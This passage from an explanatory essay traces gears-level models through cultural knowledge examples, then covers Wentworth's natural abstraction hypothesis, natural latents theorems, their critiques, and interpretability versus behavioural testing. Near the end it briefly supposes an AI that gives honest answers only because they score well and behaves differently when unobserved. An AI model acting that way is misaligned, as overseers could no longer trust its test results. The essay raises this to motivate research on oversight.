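Later work disputes what the wheel shows about understanding. A team in Lyon repeated part of the experiment and concluded that reasoning about the mechanism did contribute. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated it with 90 participants in chains of five. Each participant had five attempts and received two settings and a short theory from the person before. In all three versions, the fourth person in the chain came close to the highest possible speed. But Högberg and colleagues argue that the experiment measures only what people do and can't determine what they understand. They also used the same wheel and slope throughout, so they didn't test Wentworth's prediction that people would be more likely to work out the mechanics if they had to find good settings quickly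 for many different wheels and ramps.

### Practices that nobody can explain

Black-box knowledge can be valuable even when the people who hold it can't justify it. Wentworth takes this warning from Ben Hoffman's essay *Reason isn't magic*, which retells a popular story about manioc, a root crop also called cassava. Indigenous South Americans prepared it in several slow steps that had no obvious purpose. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa but not the method of preparing it. The steps removed cyanide, and people who skipped them could fall ill after years of eating manioc, when the cause was hard to trace.

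The story may exaggerate how blindly the method arose. Badly prepared bitter manioc can make people ill within hours, so growers could have noticed the danger and experimented on purpose. But the warning holds however the method arose, because people who inherit a practice without its reasons can't tell which steps are safe to drop, and failing to see a step's purpose is weak evidence that it has none.

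Knowing about the cyanide lets people do things that the tradition alone did not. Wentworth lists testing a new cooking method, checking a particular dish before eating it, and breeding plants with less of the poison. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* similarly argues that copied techniques keep working while the situation stays the same, but that adapting them to new materials or tasks often requires knowing why they worked.

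However, the knowledge doesn't help people by itself. According to *Children’s cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* (2024), bitter cassava is a staple for more than 600 million people. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, researchers still associate its cyanide with konzo, a disease that suddenly paralyses the legs, and with poorer mental development in children who don't have konzo. Scientists have identified the poison, but families still need either the means to remove it or something else to eat.

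### Using other people's gears

In *When Gears Go Wrong*, a short talk from July 2020, the LessWrong user mr-hire mostly agreed with Wentworth but argued that people build too many gears-level models. The talk recommends building them only in one's main field and for the most important problems one is working on. For everything else, it is enough to learn a model's inputs and outputs, meaning which problems it applies to and what kind of solution it produces. For example, someone can recognise that a dispute is a problem for game theory without being able to derive the theory's results, then hire an expert, ask for advice, or learn only the piece they need. As a rule of thumb, mr-hire says this gives 80% of the benefit for 20% of the effort.

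This advice is closer to Wentworth's view than it sounds. His argument implies that a model is worth building only if its owner will use it often enough. During the questions, one listener compared the advice to knowing a library function's signature, meaning what the function takes in and what it returns. A programmer who calls the function is treating it as a gear, and can save the effort of building and checking the inside because somebody else has done it. The advice works less well where no such expert exists, or where the borrowed model might fail under new conditions without its user noticing.

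Two other listeners doubted that the effort and the benefits can be separated so neatly. Phil Hazelden suggested that people may need some of a field's gears to sense whether the field will help with a problem. Ben Pace argued that gears get easier to learn with practice, since a firefighter who had retrained as a physicist might then take up biology quite quickly. In reply, mr-hire granted that some models are so widely useful that people should learn them in advance, but still favored the 80–20 rule in general.

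Daniel Filan, an AI researcher, asked what experiment could show how much gears-level models matter. The suggestion he got was to watch people who are good at solving problems and work out how they do it. As mr-hire acknowledged, this could show that a method is common and effective, but not that it is the best one.

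## What the idea became in alignment research

In April 2021 Wentworth began a project on whether AI systems will think in the same concepts as people. He introduced it in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), which lists *Anatomy of a Gear* among its foundations and restates its definition of a good gear as "a subsystem which abstracts well". Wentworth had first used the idea to advise people on choosing the parts of a model. In the new project, he used it to ask whether the world itself comes in such parts and whether any capable mind would find them.

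Wentworth's answer to both questions was yes, and he called this the natural abstraction hypothesis. He split it into three claims, each with its own kind of experiment:

1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much shorter than the system holds all the information that matters far away. To test this, simulate something realistic in detail and count how many numbers the distant parts depend on.
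2. Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Run the same kind of simulation and check whether a person would recognise the summaries.
3. Convergence: many kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries. Train AI systems in a simulated world whose summaries are already known, then look for those summaries inside the trained systems.

This matters for alignment because people care about trees and other people, not about arrangements of atoms. *A visual guide to natural latents* points out that if you value tulips and ask an AI to grow as many as possible, you need its concept of a tulip to match yours. If the hypothesis is true, an AI that understands the world well probably has that concept already, and its designers could specify it precisely. Otherwise, the AI might predict the world very well with nothing inside it that corresponds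 to a tulip.

Wentworth claimed that natural concepts are distinct enough for two people who both have a concept of snow to mean the same thing by it. This convergence doesn't require every mind to have every concept. His example was a tribe near the equator that never needs the concept of snow.

A reader objected that concepts depend on people's tools and tasks, citing traditional Polynesian navigators. They follow a voyage by imagining a third island and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators had just as much trouble with maps drawn from above. Both groups were describing the same sea, so people can share an environment without sharing concepts.

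Wentworth hoped to eventually build a "thermometer for abstractions", a tool that would find the summaries in any environment and present them in a standard form. The obstacle was the size of the calculation. If each of a hundred patches of a chair can be in ten states, a table listing the probability of every combination has 10^100 entries. Much of the theory that followed was an attempt to avoid such tables.

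### Reading the rotation from any patch

Wentworth returned to the gear in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022). Since any patch of the metal reveals how fast the gear is turning, the same information is available in many places. He proposed that this redundancy is what makes the rotation speed a good abstraction, and described a procedure for finding redundant information in general:

1. Divide the system into many variables, such as the positions and velocities of the atoms in each patch, and record their values.
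2. Pick one patch at random and discard its values.
3. Draw new values for it from the probabilities that the other patches imply.
4. Repeat this many times, and see which facts about the original values survive.

In the gear, the new values for a patch always fit the rotation of the rest, so the rotation speed is preserved. The patch's individual vibrations are lost because no other patch has a copy of them.

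Information survives resampling indefinitely only if its copies are perfect. For a coin and a written record of how it landed, the result lasts through any number of rounds if the record is always right. But a hundred rounds destroy almost all trace of the original toss if the record is wrong 10% of the time. The loss can be very slow when there are many imperfect copies. With a million separate measurements of a stick, a hundred rounds shift the estimated length by only about 1% of the error in a single measurement.

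Wentworth then argued that distant parts of the system are independent once someone knows all the information that survives. The argument assumes that each part interacts directly only with its neighbours, as patches of metal do. His earlier Telephone Theorem had reached a similar result, but its summary could depend on which direction counted as "far away", while the new summary works for every direction at once.

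Wentworth claimed "physics-level rigor" for the proofs. He expected them to mishandle infinite limits in subtle ways that a mathematician could fix. On that basis he called the first claim of the hypothesis, abstractability, "basically proven", though he acknowledged that he hadn't yet dealt with how many dimensions the summary has.

That is a large exception, since the claim is that the summary is short. One commenter noted that the main theorem assumes a summary and shows what it must contain, but doesn't show that a short one exists in any realistic system. The commenter also worried that the abstractions could depend on the observer, because resampling relies on somebody's probabilities. Another of the post's examples, the concept of a pencil, has a similar weakness. It starts with a collection of pencils, so somebody has already picked out the objects that the procedure was supposed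 to find.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, put the idea in a form that doesn't need infinitely many variables. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain the things it observes, such as the unknown bias of a die that explains a series of rolls. A natural latent meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once the latent is known, the observed things are independent of one another.
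- Redundancy: each of the observed things is enough by itself to work out the latent.

For two distant patches of a gear, the rotation speed satisfies redundancy, at least approximately, because a modeller can infer it from either patch. It satisfies mediation only if the patches have nothing else in common, and in a gear with a uniform but unknown temperature, they also share the temperature. The natural latent then has to include the speed, the temperature and anything else the modeller can infer from either patch, such as the type of steel. Under the test for a gear, by contrast, the modeller can leave out the temperature when the question is only about rotation. To get the speed alone as the natural latent, the modeller would have to observe less about each patch, such as only its average motion.

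The central theorem is that any latent M satisfying mediation determines any latent R satisfying redundancy. The exact case has a short proof. We can calculate R from either patch and always get the same answer. But once we know M, the patches are independent, so the two calculated values must be independent too. Two values that are always equal can be independent only if they can't vary, so once we know M, R is fixed.

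Wentworth and Lorell derive a guarantee about translation from this. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two patches but explain them with different latents, both of which satisfy mediation. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever one he chose. Bob might, for example, track every atom in the first patch. This latent is clumsy, but it satisfies mediation, and Alice's latent, the rotation speed, can be calculated from it.

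The same example shows why no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could choose the full state of either patch as his latent, so hers has to be a function of each patch's state on its own, which is the redundancy condition. His latent needn't be a function of hers, since the speed doesn't determine what every atom is doing. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

The theorem also tolerates small errors. In the paper's example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (which side came up more often), and does the same with another 1,000 flips. Once the bias is known, the two batches are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The median satisfies redundancy only approximately, because the two batches don't always have the same median.

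Someone who has seen the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, which make up about 6% of the possibilities and for which the median is almost a toss-up. The theorem allows for twice this error, so it implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

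The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to agree on their predictions and on how to divide what they observe into two parts. Rough agreement may not be enough, as Wentworth had shown in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). For example, two agents might be predicting two strings of a million random bits each. One agent is nearly certain that the second string copies the first, so its natural latent is the whole string. The other is nearly certain that the strings are unrelated, so its natural latent is empty. If each gives the other's view a probability of 2^-50, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits on the standard measure, but their latents differ by a million bits.

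Natural latents also don't always exist. The coin toss and its record, which is wrong 10% of the time, share information, but no fact about the toss can be read with certainty from both. If the latent is the toss itself, the record leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, while an empty latent leaves about 0.53 bits of shared information unexplained.

Finally, the theorem doesn't show that real minds use natural latents, even where such latents exist. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited bandwidth to use them because natural latents are the smallest latents that satisfy mediation, but they offer this as an intuition.

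### The 2023 critique and what has changed since

The most detailed criticism, Chan, Lang and Jenner's *Natural Abstractions* (2023), came before the natural latents paper. They wrote out formal proofs of some of Wentworth's results and then listed what was missing. They thought the subject was important for alignment but advised readers not to treat the theorems as much evidence for the hypothesis.

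One gap was that the theorems cover what information a system holds but not how it is stored. An encrypted message contains the same information as the original, but nobody without the key can use it. Wentworth agreed, and said that this was his main current work. The 2025 theorem still has this gap. It guarantees that Alice's concept is a function of Bob's, but working out that function could be hopelessly hard, and someone trying to read an AI's concepts needs a translation they can carry out.

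The critics also pointed out that the results depend on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Their positions share redundant information, because either one reveals the side. That redundancy disappears if the particles are described instead by their centre of mass and the distance between them, because the distance carries no information about the side. Wentworth answered that physical influence is local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world into patches of space and time. One critic remained doubtful, because physicists often find the centre of mass a reasonable variable. The 2025 paper doesn't settle this dispute, because it assumes that both agents divide their observations in the same way.

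Their third complaint was that a theorem about what survives at infinite distance may have little to do with gears. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but in another galaxy it is lost in the noise. Wentworth accepted this too, and later admitted that the finite case had been harder than he expected. The 2025 paper does make progress on this, because its theorems apply to two nearby patches and state how errors add up.

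Wentworth also withdrew the phrase "basically proven", saying he had been "a bit overexcited". He had assumed from experience with physics that distant parts would share few quantities exactly, but he no longer thought this was true in general.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also worried that nearly two years of work had produced no major experiments on a hypothesis that Wentworth considered mainly empirical. He replied that he had run some fairly simple checks on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and that he used experiments to find the right theory rather than to persuade others.

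The evidence from other people's networks is mixed. Image-recognition networks often develop similar internal features, and researchers can often align one network's representations with another's. But a 2023 experiment by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, which the critique cites, found that networks trained on the same mathematical task learned different representations, even with the same architecture and data order. Wentworth and Lorell cite the similarities as ample evidence of convergence. This seems too strong for the claim that matters to alignment, because networks could resemble one another, and us, only because they were trained on similar human-made data.

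Since then most of the progress has been mathematical. One problem concerned latents that contain some randomness of their own. For example, cold weather might fog your mirror and give you goose pimples. The temperature explains why the two go together, and once you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin. You still don't know the exact temperature, but there should be a coarser variable that you do know, which here is roughly whether it is cold enough to fog the mirror. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, that such a variable always exists, but one of its steps turned out to be invalid.

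Lorell proved the result a year later, after about a month of work with language models, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. The coarser variable's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the original latent. Others soon reduced this factor to 96 and showed that it can't be lower than about 1.95. Even with a factor of 96, if the original latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the coarser variable's error could be as high as 0.96 bits, which makes the guarantee nearly useless for a yes-or-no concept. Lorell's tests suggest that the true factor is about 2.

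A related theory deals with another gap the critique raised, that Wentworth's mathematics lumped all the shared information together instead of separating it into concepts. Sam Eisenstat's theory, which Abram Demski introduced to LessWrong readers in *Condensation* (2025), gives each group of observations its own latent variable. In a hot gearbox with two unconnected gears, one latent variable could hold the temperature that all the patches share, and each gear could have another for its speed. Eisenstat also proved that, under strict conditions, two agents who organise their models this way end up with matching concepts.

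The field is still small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a directory of AI safety research, estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

### Opening a neural network or testing its behaviour

A commenter on *Anatomy of a Gear* compared it to a research agenda for interpreting neural networks, which the commenter described as defining "how well a neural net can be described in terms of gears". The two gearboxes that behave alike from the outside illustrate the basic argument for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network. One AI might answer honestly because it aims to be honest, and another because honest answers score well in tests. Both would pass the same tests, but they might behave differently when no one is checking.

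Networks can differ in this way in practice. Chan, Lang and Jenner cite McCoy, Min and Linzen, who found in 2019 that different training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently to other tasks.

Opening the network helps only if researchers can understand what they find. Wentworth thinks that many of them try to turn a network into readable pseudocode without a good enough account of what its parts represent in the world. His critics replied that the two tasks go together, because we usually understand a network's inputs and can test what an internal signal means by working out how the network transforms them. Wentworth answered that a network already is a circuit with inputs we understand, so if that were enough, there would be no interpretability problem. He thinks the method works for small circuits, such as those that detect edges in an image, but soon breaks down in later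 layers. One critic agreed about the difficulty but wasn't sure how a theory of abstraction would solve it.

The test for a good gear suggests a way to check a proposed component of a network. A researcher can hold the component's summary fixed, replace the rest of its activity with activity recorded on other inputs, and count how often the network's output changes. If the output rarely changes, the summary accounts for most of what the component does. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the related argument that an internal variable is meaningful to the extent that manipulating it has predictable, reproducible effects. It also argues that several sets of variables can represent the same structure equally well, so passing such a test doesn't show that a researcher has found the only correct way to divide the network into parts.

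Behavioural testing has practical advantages, since a developer can test a model without first finding its parts and can reuse the test on the next model. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda's result suggests that a map of one network's internals may not fit the next. By Wentworth's argument about investment, a map that researchers must redraw for every model is worth making only if the model will be in use for a long time or a failure would be very serious.

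An incomplete map can also give false confidence. If the known components explain 90% of a network's outputs, the dangerous behaviour may be in the other 10%. But behavioural tests can't cover every situation either, and a developer who knows something about the internals has a better idea of which situations to try. For example, if researchers find a component that responds to signs of being tested, they can suppress it and run the same tests again.
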